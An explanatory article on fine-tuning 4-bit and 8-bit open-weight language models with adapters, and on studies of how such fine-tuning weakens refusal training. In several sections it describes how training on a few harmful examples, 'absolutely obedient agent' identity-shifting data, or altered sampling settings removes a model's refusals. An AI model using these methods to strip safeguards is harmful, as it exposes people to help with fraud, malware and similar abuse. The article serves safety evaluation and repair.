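# Fine-tuning quantised language models on modest hardware without losing their safety training

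## Quantisation, adapters and how safety is measured

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular task or subject. Anyone who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, can do this, and several companies publish theirs. These open-weight models are large, though, and many people who adapt them have only one or two graphics processors (GPUs). Two techniques make fine-tuning possible on such hardware. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. Adapters are a small number of new weights added to the model, and only these change during training.

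Makers of these models also train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Safety alignment here means only this trained tendency to refuse or to answer safely. It depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so any change to the weights may weaken it, even a change made for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The memory sum

A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits (half a byte). A quantised file is slightly larger than this because it also holds scaling constants, which the software needs to turn the 4-bit codes back into usable numbers. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or about 0.44 GB for this model. Actual memory use is higher still. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,048 MB for the 4-bit base of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model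 during training. Generating text takes further memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far.

Training all of a model's weights takes far more memory than storing them. Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight, and the usual mixed-precision set-up also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that small updates are not lost to rounding. *ZeRO* (2019) put the total at 16 bytes per weight, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises the same figure.

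| Item | Bytes per weight | For 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

This count leaves out activations, the intermediate values that training also has to hold in memory. The total also varies with the set-up. Dettmers and colleagues put ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per weight. On either count, full fine-tuning of even a small model needs more than the 24 GB on a good consumer GPU, so it is out of reach for a team with one card.

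### Rounding four weights by hand

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse grid. In the simplest scheme, the software computes a scale for each block of weights by dividing the block's largest magnitude by the largest integer the format allows. Four bits are enough for the integers from −7 to 7, so the block 0.12, −0.70, 0.33, 0.04 has a scale of 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by 0.1 and rounding gives 1, −7, 3, 0. The file stores these integers and the scale, and multiplying each integer by the scale restores an approximation of the original weights.

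| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

No error can exceed 0.05, half the scale. But the relative error is uneven, since the largest weight is stored exactly and the smallest is rounded to zero. At 8 bits the integers run from −127 to 127, the scale falls to about 0.0055, and the worst error in this block is about 0.0014, nearly thirty times smaller.

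One very large weight increases the rounding error of the other weights in its block. If the second weight were −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero. Quantisers therefore cut each weight matrix into small blocks, often of 32, 64 or 128 weights, and give each block its own scale. Smaller blocks reduce the error but add more constants to store.

Rounding a finished model in this way, without retraining, is called post-training quantisation. The simplest version needs only the weights. GPTQ rounds a matrix a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to change the layer's output on sample text as little as possible. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest inputs, then rescales them to reduce their rounding error. GGUF is a file format from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and can store weights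 rounded under several schemes. A common one, Q4_K, groups 256 weights into a super-block of eight sub-blocks and, as *QATFactory* (2026) describes, also quantises the sub-blocks' scales and offsets.

GPTQ and AWQ rely on a small sample of text, called calibration data. *QuantForge* (2026), a recent post-training method with a GPTQ step, starts from 16-bit weights and uses 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) each, about 262,000 tokens in all. If the passages contain no harmful requests, the procedure does not check whether the rounded model still refuses such requests.

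Quantisation-aware training puts the rounding inside the training loop instead. *InfiX-V1* (2026) explains the method plainly. On the forward pass, the software rounds the weights to the 4-bit grid and expands them again, so the model's output and errors reflect the rounded values. The backward pass works out how to change each weight, but a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and training would stall. The standard solution, the straight-through estimator, treats the rounding on the backward pass as though it had changed nothing. The optimiser keeps adjusting the underlying higher-precision weights until their rounded versions work well. When a maker does this during the stage that teaches refusal, the model learns to refuse with rounded weights in place, which is not possible with post-training quantisation.

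The grid in *InfiX-V1* is MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two, so storage takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. Before scaling, the possible magnitudes are unevenly spaced at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Quantisation shrinks the stored model but does nothing about the other 98 GB in the training sum. For that, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix W and learning a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

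W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, and the adapter has rank 16. Then B is 4096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4096. The frozen matrix W holds about 16.8 million weights, and the adapter holds 2 × 16 × 4096 = 131,072, less than 0.8% as many. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser averages. At 16 bytes per trained weight, training the adapter takes about 2 MB, compared with about 268 MB for training all of W.

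A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the unaltered model. The software also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting that acts much like the learning rate. After training, a team can keep the adapter as a separate small file or merge it by adding the scaled product to W, which leaves one ordinary model file. Merging removes the extra computation that a separate adapter requires at every step.

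An adapter's small parameter count is a poor guide to how much it can change the model. The adapter's update, BA, has as many entries as the weight matrix W, so those 131,072 parameters can change all 16.8 million weights at once, though only in a restricted pattern. There is no reason to assume that a small adapter leaves the model's refusals unchanged.

LoRA still needs the frozen base in memory, which takes 14 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. Dettmers and colleagues reduced that memory too with QLoRA, which stores the base in 4 bits and trains 16-bit adapters on top. When the computation reaches a base matrix, the software expands it to 16 bits, multiplies, and adds the adapter's contribution. Gradients pass through the expanded matrix to the adapter, but the stored 4-bit weights never change. The adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model took up 26 MB. The group used QLoRA to fine-tune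 a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU.

Its 4-bit format, NF4 (NormalFloat), is a list of sixteen values from −1 to 1. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues spaced the values closely near zero and widely at the ends. The two smallest non-negative values are 0 and about 0.080, while the two largest are about 0.723 and 1. To quantise a block of 64 weights, the software divides each weight by the largest magnitude in the block and picks the nearest value on the list.

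Double quantisation then reduces the memory used by the scaling constants by quantising them too. It stores each constant in 8 bits, plus one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them. The overhead falls from 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits, which saves about a third of a gigabyte for 7 billion weights.

The method preserves task accuracy well. Across LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues found that NF4 with double quantisation averaged 53.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 53.0 for 16-bit adapters and 52.2 for an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format. MMLU does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these scores do not show that the method matches 16-bit adapters on refusal.

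*AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) cites several studies that found QLoRA trains at 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of plain LoRA, because it must keep expanding the quantised weights. The paper also notes that some popular "4-bit" models, such as the dynamic versions from the fine-tuning company Unsloth, keep chosen layers at 16 bits. Two files labelled "4-bit" may therefore contain different mixtures of precisions.

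### Three pipelines from training to serving

A small team can put these pieces together in several ways, and three of them cover most of the practice.

1. Train an adapter on a 4-bit base and serve the adapter on that same base.
2. Train an adapter at 16 bits, merge it, then quantise the merged model.
3. Train an adapter on a 4-bit base, merge it into the original 16-bit weights, then quantise the result to another format, such as AWQ or a GGUF type.

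With the same-base pipeline, users get the weights that the team trained, and any tests the team ran were on those same weights. However, the team has to keep the adapter separate at serving time and use a serving program that supports the training format.

If a team trains at 16 bits and quantises afterwards, the merged 16-bit model matches what the team trained, but the final rounding can erase or exaggerate the adapter's changes. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.33 in a block with scale 0.1 rounds to 0.3. If the adapter adds 0.01, the result, 0.34, still rounds to 0.3 and the change is lost. If it adds 0.03, the result, 0.36, rounds to 0.4, so a change of 0.03 becomes one of 0.1. Fine-tuning typically makes many small changes, so this rounding matters both for the task the team trained and for any safety repair it made through an adapter.

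The third pipeline is the convenient one because it needs little memory for training and ends in whatever format the serving software runs fastest. Its drawback is that different 4-bit formats place their grid points differently. The table below shows the same block of four weights after rounding in three formats (the MXFP4 column uses a scale of 0.125).

| Original weight | 4-bit integers | NF4 | MXFP4 |
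|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| −0.70 | −0.700 | −0.700 | −0.750 |
| 0.33 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| 0.04 | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

Write Q₁ for rounding to the training format and Q₂ for rounding to the serving format. During training, the model computed with Q₁(W) + BA. The server runs Q₂(W + BA). The difference is

[W − Q₁(W)] + [Q₂(W + BA) − (W + BA)]

The first bracket is the rounding error of the training format. The adapter was trained with that error present and may have partly compensated for it. Merging the adapter into the original weights removes the error but keeps the compensation. The second bracket is the new rounding error introduced by the serving format. The adapter was therefore never trained with the final base. It was not tested with it either if the team ran its safety test straight after training and before the merge, which is the natural time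 to do it.

A team can remove the first bracket by merging the adapter into the expanded 4-bit weights instead of the originals, so that the merged file matches what the team trained. Islam mentions QA-LoRA as a variant of QLoRA designed for merging. The second bracket remains either way, so it makes sense to run the safety test on the final file.

### Models that start out in 4 bits

All of this assumes that there is a 16-bit original to compare with, which is no longer a safe assumption for several leading open-weight models.

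OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models, in which most of the network is split into "experts" and only a few are used for each token. The experts hold more than 90% of the parameters, and OpenAI kept their weights in MXFP4 during post-training, the stage after general pretraining. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and fits in 16 GB of memory, so it is the obvious candidate for a team with one GPU. Calling it "4-bit" is imprecise, because about 19.1 billion of its weights take 4.25 bits each, or 10.2 GB, and the remaining 1.8 billion take 16 bits each, or 3.6 GB, about a quarter of the total. The sum agrees with the 12.8 GiB that OpenAI lists for the file (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB).

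Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, does much the same. Its card for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a model with a trillion parameters, reports quantisation-aware training of the expert weights as 4-bit integers during post-training. The card for its successor, *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion parameters, reports MXFP4 weights and quantisation-aware training from supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, onward. Both models are far too big for one or two GPUs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also has 4-bit experts, with its other parameters in 8 bits, according to NVIDIA. For the same family, the documentation of vLLM, a widely used serving program, lists 4-bit experts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8-bit experts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. A base version normally comes before the training that teaches refusal, so the more precise Base model is not a useful reference point for safety. Moonshot published the weights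 of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Precision may change with each release, so a team should check a new model's card before planning a comparison.

Most studies of quantisation and safety measure a 16-bit model, quantise it, measure again and report the difference. For models released with 4-bit weights, the maker's own results already come from the quantised version, so they provide no full-precision baseline. OpenAI's page for *gpt-oss-20b* states that all evaluations used the same MXFP4 quantisation, and Moonshot reports all its K2 Thinking benchmarks at 4 bits. Moonshot does tell users how to convert K2 Thinking to 16 bits, but the conversion only unpacks the 4-bit values into a larger format, which makes the file about four times larger without recovering lost detail. In a thread titled *BF16 when?* on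 Kimi K3's Hugging Face page, a user asked for a 16-bit version, and other users replied that none exists because Moonshot had trained the model in MXFP4. Strictly speaking, quantisation-aware training does adjust a higher-precision copy of the weights, but Moonshot neither released nor tested that copy.

When a team modifies a model released in 4-bit form, the sensible baseline is the released checkpoint. Converting these models again is already common. NVIDIA (2026) published Kimi K3 in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, in August, and VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* regroups the weights into blocks of 128. Both conversions round weights that were already on a 4-bit grid. A team does something similar when it unpacks gpt-oss-20b to 16 bits, trains an adapter and quantises the merged model, and it cannot assume the weights will return to the original grid.

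### Refusal tests and judges

To find out whether any of this has weakened a model's refusals, researchers send it a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often it complies. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe such lists as refusal benchmarks: sets of questions to which the only safe response is to decline. The one they use, SORRY-Bench, has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from insults to terrorism to unqualified medical advice. The headline figure is the attack success rate:

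attack success rate = harmful or compliant answers / harmful requests sent

If a model complies with 44 of the 440 requests, its rate is 10%, and a lower rate is safer. Studies also use the terms harmfulness rate, harmful score and fulfilment rate for much the same quantity, but the definitions differ enough to cause problems.

Each model produces hundreds of answers to label, so people rarely do the labelling. The crudest automatic judge is a keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". It is free to run, but it mislabels answers in which a model apologises and then complies. Most recent studies use a second language model as the judge. The SORRY-Bench judge is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on 2,640 human-labelled answers. It agreed with human labels at 81% on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. This is good, but it still leaves a fair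 number of disputed answers in every run. Different judges can also label the same text differently, so rates from studies that used different judges are not directly comparable.

A compliant answer is not always harmful. Fraser and colleagues show one answer to a hate-speech request that the judge counted as compliance although its content was essentially harmless. The attack success rate can also make a damaged model look safer than it is. The rate falls if quantisation or training leaves the model unable to write a coherent answer, or if training makes it refuse everything. A low rate is therefore informative only alongside a test showing that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

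Measured rates also vary by chance. With 440 requests and a true rate near 50%, sampling error alone gives a margin of roughly five percentage points either way. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed also changes the result. A difference of two or three points between two versions of a model is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

### The 2023 result on harmless data

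*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), made fine-tuning a safety question for ordinary users. They tested two models that were current at the time, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. This definition is strict, since an answer that scored 4 does not count.

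After five passes over 100 openly harmful examples, the harmfulness rate reached 80.0% for Llama-2 and 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues also tested benign fine-tuning, meaning training on data with no harmful content, and the results were less expected. They trained both models for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
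|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Llama-2 gave one fully harmful answer in 330 before fine-tuning on Alpaca and 53 after, a difference too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. The fine-tuned model complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, so an average over all categories can hide weaknesses in particular ones.

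Qi and colleagues offered two explanations without deciding between them. The model may forget its safety training as new examples overwrite it, or training only on helpful answers may shift its balance from declining towards helping. Mixing refusal examples into the training data partly helped. Adding 500 of them to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. Both were still several times the rate before fine-tuning.

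Both models are now old, and the exact percentages are specific to them and to that judge, but the direction of the effect has held up better. Fraser and colleagues cite later work that found it in Llama-3.1 and Mistral models, and in a Llama-2 model trained only on grade-school mathematics. In their main Llama-2 runs, though, Qi and colleagues updated every weight of an unquantised model, which takes the amount of memory calculated above, whereas a team with one GPU would train an adapter on a 4-bit base.

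## The Q-resafe study: fine-tuning at four and eight bits

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2 without quantising it, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning does more damage to a model held in 4 bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied that question with the same model in *Q-resafe*. They measured how far four quantisation methods weaken refusal, then proposed a repair, also called Q-resafe. The ICML 2025 proceedings list the paper under a longer title, *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*.

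Llama-2 complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantisation and with 42.3% after QLoRA training on harmless conversations at 4 bits. The rate at 8 bits was almost as high, which casts doubt on low precision as the cause, and the paper lacks the comparison that would show whether it was. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that quantisation methods designed around usefulness "inherently compromise safety".

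### Models, methods and training data

The study covers Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct, each at 8 and 4 bits. Gemma starts out less safe than Llama, with an attack success rate of 9.2%. The four quantisation methods involve very different amounts of training.

| Method | How it quantises | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Rounds the finished model | Nothing |
| AQLM | Stores groups of weights as sums of entries from learned codebooks | The codebooks and some small remaining parameters |
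| LLM-QAT | Rounds inside the training loop | All weights |
| QLoRA | Rounds the base once and freezes it | An adapter |

For the three methods that involve training, Chen and colleagues used three kinds of data. The benign data came from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. The directly harmful data paired ten requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, with answers that comply. The indirectly harmful data followed Qi and colleagues' identity-shifting method, in which ten examples teach the model that it is an "absolutely obedient agent" and should announce its obedience at the start of each answer. In Qi and colleagues' version, the tasks are innocent, such as writing something funny about cats or explaining a pasta dish, and neither OpenAI's moderation filter nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. Fine-tuning on these examples for five passes still raised Llama-2's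 harmfulness rate from 0% to 72.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested the models trained on benign or directly harmful data with AdvBench requests, using a system prompt that included the instruction to "always execute users' instructions". Teams that leave out this instruction may see lower rates of harmful responses. The ten harmful training examples also came from AdvBench, but even if all ten stayed in the test, they could directly add only about two percentage points.

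### What training did to Llama-2

These are the attack success rates for Llama-2 at 4 bits, against 0.3% for the original model:

| Method | Benign data | Indirectly harmful data | Directly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples removed most of the model's refusals under every method. The methods differed much more with benign data, and QLoRA, the one a small team is most likely to use, did worst. The order was the same for Gemma, with 25.3% for AQLM, 20.7% for LLM-QAT and 39.4% for QLoRA.

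Ordinary quality tests barely reveal this loss of safety. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Llama-2 scored 6.65 before quantisation, 6.40 after QLoRA and 6.71 after LLM-QAT. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, fell further under QLoRA, from 71.4% to 63.9%. A team could easily accept either drop as a normal effect of compression.

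Chen and colleagues attribute QLoRA's poor result to the small number of weights it trains. They argue that LLM-QAT retains more of the original model's abilities because it adjusts every weight. Training fewer weights also gave a worse result without quantisation. When Qi and colleagues trained 16-bit Llama-2 on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate was 16.1% after updating every weight and 25.2% with LoRA. The number of trained weights may not be the reason, however, because the two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes. Qi and colleagues used the settings recommended for each method, which made the learning rate five times higher for LoRA.

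### Whether low precision is to blame

If rounding caused most of the damage, finer rounding should prevent most of it. Chen and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2 with UltraChat as the training data:

| Bits per weight | QLoRA | AQLM | LLM-QAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.7% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 42.3% | 18.5% | 16.9% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 40.1% | 36.9% |

In the simple integer scheme, the 8-bit grid is about eighteen times finer than the 4-bit grid (127/7), yet QLoRA's rate is only 0.6 points lower at 8 bits. That difference is about three requests in 520, well within the margin of roughly four points from sampling error alone. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the grid only about 2.3 times coarser, but the rate rises by 25 points. This pattern suggests that fine-tuning causes most of the damage at 8 and 4 bits, and that rounding becomes a serious problem in its own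 right below 4 bits.

Precision seems to matter somewhat more with the identity-shifting data. QLoRA's rate was 76.7% at 8 bits and 83.4% at 4 bits, and LLM-QAT's was 76.1% and 82.9%. Sampling error alone would not usually produce gaps of nearly seven points. But each figure appears to come from a single training run, and another random seed could shift it.

The argument also depends on how much benign data was used in training, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The description of the design mentions ten random samples from UltraChat, but the ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, refer to a full pass over the roughly 200,000 conversations in UltraChat_200k. A single pass over ten harmless conversations would change an adapter very little, especially at the appendix's learning rate of 0.000005. If QLoRA training used only those ten, fine-tuning can hardly explain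 a rate of 42%, and the cause must be the quantised base or the test set-up. A full pass over 200,000 conversations could plausibly explain it. The larger figure is more likely, because both the appendix and the ablations favour it.

### The missing 16-bit comparison

An 8-bit run is only a stand-in for what is really needed, which is the same fine-tuning on the 16-bit model. The appendix appears to supply this, with a row for a 16-bit baseline in each table of fine-tuning results. In the table for benign data, however, the entry for the baseline after fine-tuning is blank. The tables for harmful data do have figures:

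| Training data for Llama-2 | 16-bit | QLoRA, 8 bits | QLoRA, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 50.0% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 50 harmful examples | 80.0% | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| 100 harmful examples | 80.3% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| Identity shifting, 3 passes | 54.2% | 75.2% | 78.4% |
| Identity shifting, 5 passes | 72.1% | 77.8% | 84.9% |
| Identity shifting, 10 passes | 68.2% | 76.7% | 83.4% |

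The six figures in the 16-bit column also appear in the 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, identical to the decimal place except that the entries for 50 and 100 examples are swapped. Two independent experiments would almost never agree so closely, so Chen and colleagues very probably copied the figures. If so, the 16-bit figures come from full fine-tuning instead of an adapter, and from a test with different requests and stricter scoring. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the columns, which would otherwise be strong evidence against quantised bases.

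Qi and colleagues also tested some of their fine-tuned models on AdvBench, using a keyword rule to judge the responses, which allows a fairer comparison. The unquantised Llama-2 scored 95.6% after training on 100 harmful examples, nearly the same as QLoRA's 95.7% at 4 bits. After identity shifting it scored 93.9%, higher than QLoRA's 83.4%. On this evidence, using a 4-bit base did not make the effects of harmful fine-tuning worse.

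The effect of quantisation is less clear after benign fine-tuning. The unquantised model scored 5.2% on AdvBench after training on Alpaca, far below QLoRA's 42.3% after UltraChat. But the two runs used different data and system prompts and trained different weights, so precision may not explain the gap. A rate that high certainly does not require quantisation. On their own 330 requests, Qi and colleagues raised the unquantised model's rate from 16.1% to 46.4% by training on the same Alpaca data with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

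The Gemma rows are more useful, because the 2023 paper did not cover Gemma and the 16-bit figures are presumably new measurements.

| Harmful examples for Gemma | 16-bit | QLoRA, 8 bits | QLoRA, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.3% | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| 50 | 68.9% | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

With ten examples, 4-bit QLoRA is 19 points worse than the 16-bit model and 8-bit QLoRA is 17 points worse, so coarse rounding explains little of the gap. A difference in training method or learning rate is a more likely cause. With 50 or 100 examples, the gap nearly disappears.

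In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best-matched comparison on newer models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GLM-4-9B and Gemma-2-9B on up to 390 harmful questions with harmful answers, using six methods, including LoRA and QLoRA. They then sent each model 1,900 unsafe questions and judged the answers by a majority vote of three models, which agreed with human labels at 0.84 on a sample. ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, damaged safety most. LoRA and QLoRA were both in the next tier, though Gemma-2 resisted both.

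These results cover deliberate misuse, which often damages safety so much that lower precision can add little further harm. A team fine-tuning on harmless data needs to know whether a 4-bit base turns a small loss of safety into a larger one. Testing this requires training the same adapter in the same way on a 4-bit base and a higher-precision one, as in Le's comparison of LoRA on 16-bit and GPTQ bases. A team with a 24 GB card can often run this test on a 7-billion-parameter model if it uses short training examples and small batches.

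### AWQ and the changed sampling settings

AWQ involves no fine-tuning, yet Chen and colleagues list it at 42.4% for Llama-2 at 4 bits, level with QLoRA. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that rounding alone does as much harm as QLoRA training. Because AWQ has no training data to vary, Chen and colleagues varied the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token of the answer. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Changing these settings is a known way to get past a model's refusals, and it works on unquantised models too.

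| Setting for Llama-2 | 16-bit | AWQ, 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

The 42.4% is the highest of the six results at 4 bits. The 16-bit model complied with 25.1% of requests at the same setting, so quantisation added about 17 points. The change in sampling accounts for most of the rest. A table in the appendix obscures this by listing 0.3% for the 16-bit model next to 42.4% for the 4-bit one.

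Even the 17 points may overstate the effect of rounding. Averaged over the six settings, the rates are 24.6% at 16 bits, 34.6% at 8 bits and 36.4% at 4 bits. The step to 8 bits, where the rounding error is tiny, adds 10 points, while the much coarser step to 4 bits adds only 1.8. Some other difference between the 16-bit and quantised runs, perhaps in the software or the prompt format, would explain this pattern better than rounding.

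The appendix contains a similar puzzle. Chen and colleagues measure three common formats there without their repair. LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, scores 19.2%, NF4 scores 23.9% and FP4, the ordinary 4-bit floating-point format, scores 35.2%. If rounding to NF4, the format QLoRA uses, took Llama-2 from 0.3% to 23.9% by itself, it would account for more than half of QLoRA's damage. But the appendix does not give the sampling settings for these runs, and the LLM.int8() figure conflicts with later work. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantisation generally reduces safety but that LLM.int8() often matches or beats full precision. It also found Gemma-7B-Instruct unusually sensitive to quantisation, whereas in the AWQ runs above Gemma's rate rose by at most 7.5 points, less than half of Llama-2's largest rise.

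To separate the effects of rounding from those of sampling, a study has to vary both and test every combination. Prasad and Pal (2026) use this factorial design in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. A team can do the same on a small scale by testing its 16-bit and 4-bit models at the sampling settings it will use in deployment.

### The case that quantised models are more fragile

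*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) argues that, contrary to what the 8-bit results suggest, quantised models are substantially more likely than full-precision ones to lose their safety alignment during fine-tuning. It supports this with interpretability analyses, which examine a model's internal workings, and a theoretical argument that traces the problem to rounding error in two stages.

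The paper calls the first stage an initial safety shift. The quantised base model has weights W + E, where W is the original weight matrix and E is the rounding error. Fine-tuning therefore starts from W + E, rather than from W as it would with a 16-bit model. If E has slightly weakened the model's refusals, the model is already less safe when training begins.

The error then distorts the optimisation path, meaning the sequence of changes that training makes. Each change follows the gradient, and the gradient at W + E differs from the gradient at W. A textbook approximation for small errors illustrates the effect:

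g(W + E) ≈ g(W) + HE

Here g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. QLoRA keeps the base frozen, so E remains and a similar deviation enters at every step. Over T steps with learning rate η, the deviations add up to roughly ηT × HE, so a long training run can end some distance from where it would have ended at 16 bits. This drift does not necessarily make the model less safe. Its effect on safety depends on the model and the data, so it needs measurement.

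The proposed remedy, Explicit-Safety Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning (ExSQF), addresses each stage. LoRA starts with BA at zero, but ExSQF sets the adapter's starting values from the quantisation error E, combined with a projection through a "safety matrix", so that the adapter offsets the early shift in safety. A product of two thin matrices cannot cancel all of E, because rounding error resembles noise spread in every direction, but a projection can give priority to the part that matters for refusal. After training, a refinement step corrects the deviation in the path. The paper reports that ExSQF restores safety better than earlier methods while preserving task performance, and that it outperforms even a safety-aware method applied at full precision.

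On the ExSQF account, damage should grow with the size of E. The steep rise in the Q-resafe figures from 4 bits to 3 and then to 2 fits this. But E is also much larger at 4 bits than at 8, and QLoRA's rate on benign data barely differed between them. So the mechanism may be real but contribute little at 4 bits, at least for Llama-2 on UltraChat. The interpretability results might also reflect internal changes too small to alter many answers.

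Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) ran a broader survey in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They tested 66 quantised variants of four models on four safety benchmarks, covering four post-training methods and two that quantise during training. One of the benchmarks is their own OpenMiniSafety, with 1,067 questions, for which they published 4,268 human-labelled answers. Human labels avoid the judge errors that affect most of this work. Both kinds of method could weaken safety, but the two that quantise during training, QLoRA and a method built on the straight-through estimator, did worse. No method was best across all benchmarks, models and bit-widths. For example, AWQ and QUIK did well at 4 bits, while AQLM did well at 2.

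QLoRA's poor result agrees with Chen and colleagues, and because it comes from a separate team using different tests, it is less likely to be a quirk of one laboratory's set-up. But comparing QLoRA with AWQ changes two things at once, because QLoRA trains the model and AWQ does not. The result fits equally well with 4-bit bases being fragile and with fine-tuning doing the damage at any precision. On present evidence, a team should assume that QLoRA training can weaken refusals substantially, and should not rely on a 16-bit or 8-bit base to prevent it.

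### How the Q-resafe repair works

The repair uses the original 16-bit model as a teacher for the quantised one. It needs no human labels and runs in four steps.

1. Take a set of prompts and generate two answers to each, one from the 16-bit model and one from the quantised model. Label the 16-bit model's answer as preferred and the other as rejected.
2. Score every weight for its importance to safety and mark the highest-scoring share, written τ.
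3. Train a LoRA adapter on the answer pairs, changing only the parts that correspond to marked weights.
4. Round the adapter's product BA to the format of the quantised model and add it to the stored weights.

The first step automatically labels the 16-bit model's answer as the better one, which is fairly crude because that will sometimes be wrong. If the prompts are as harmless as those in UltraChat, few of the pairs can contain a refusal, so any gain in safety has to come from making the quantised model more like the original in general. Chen and colleagues describe this as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

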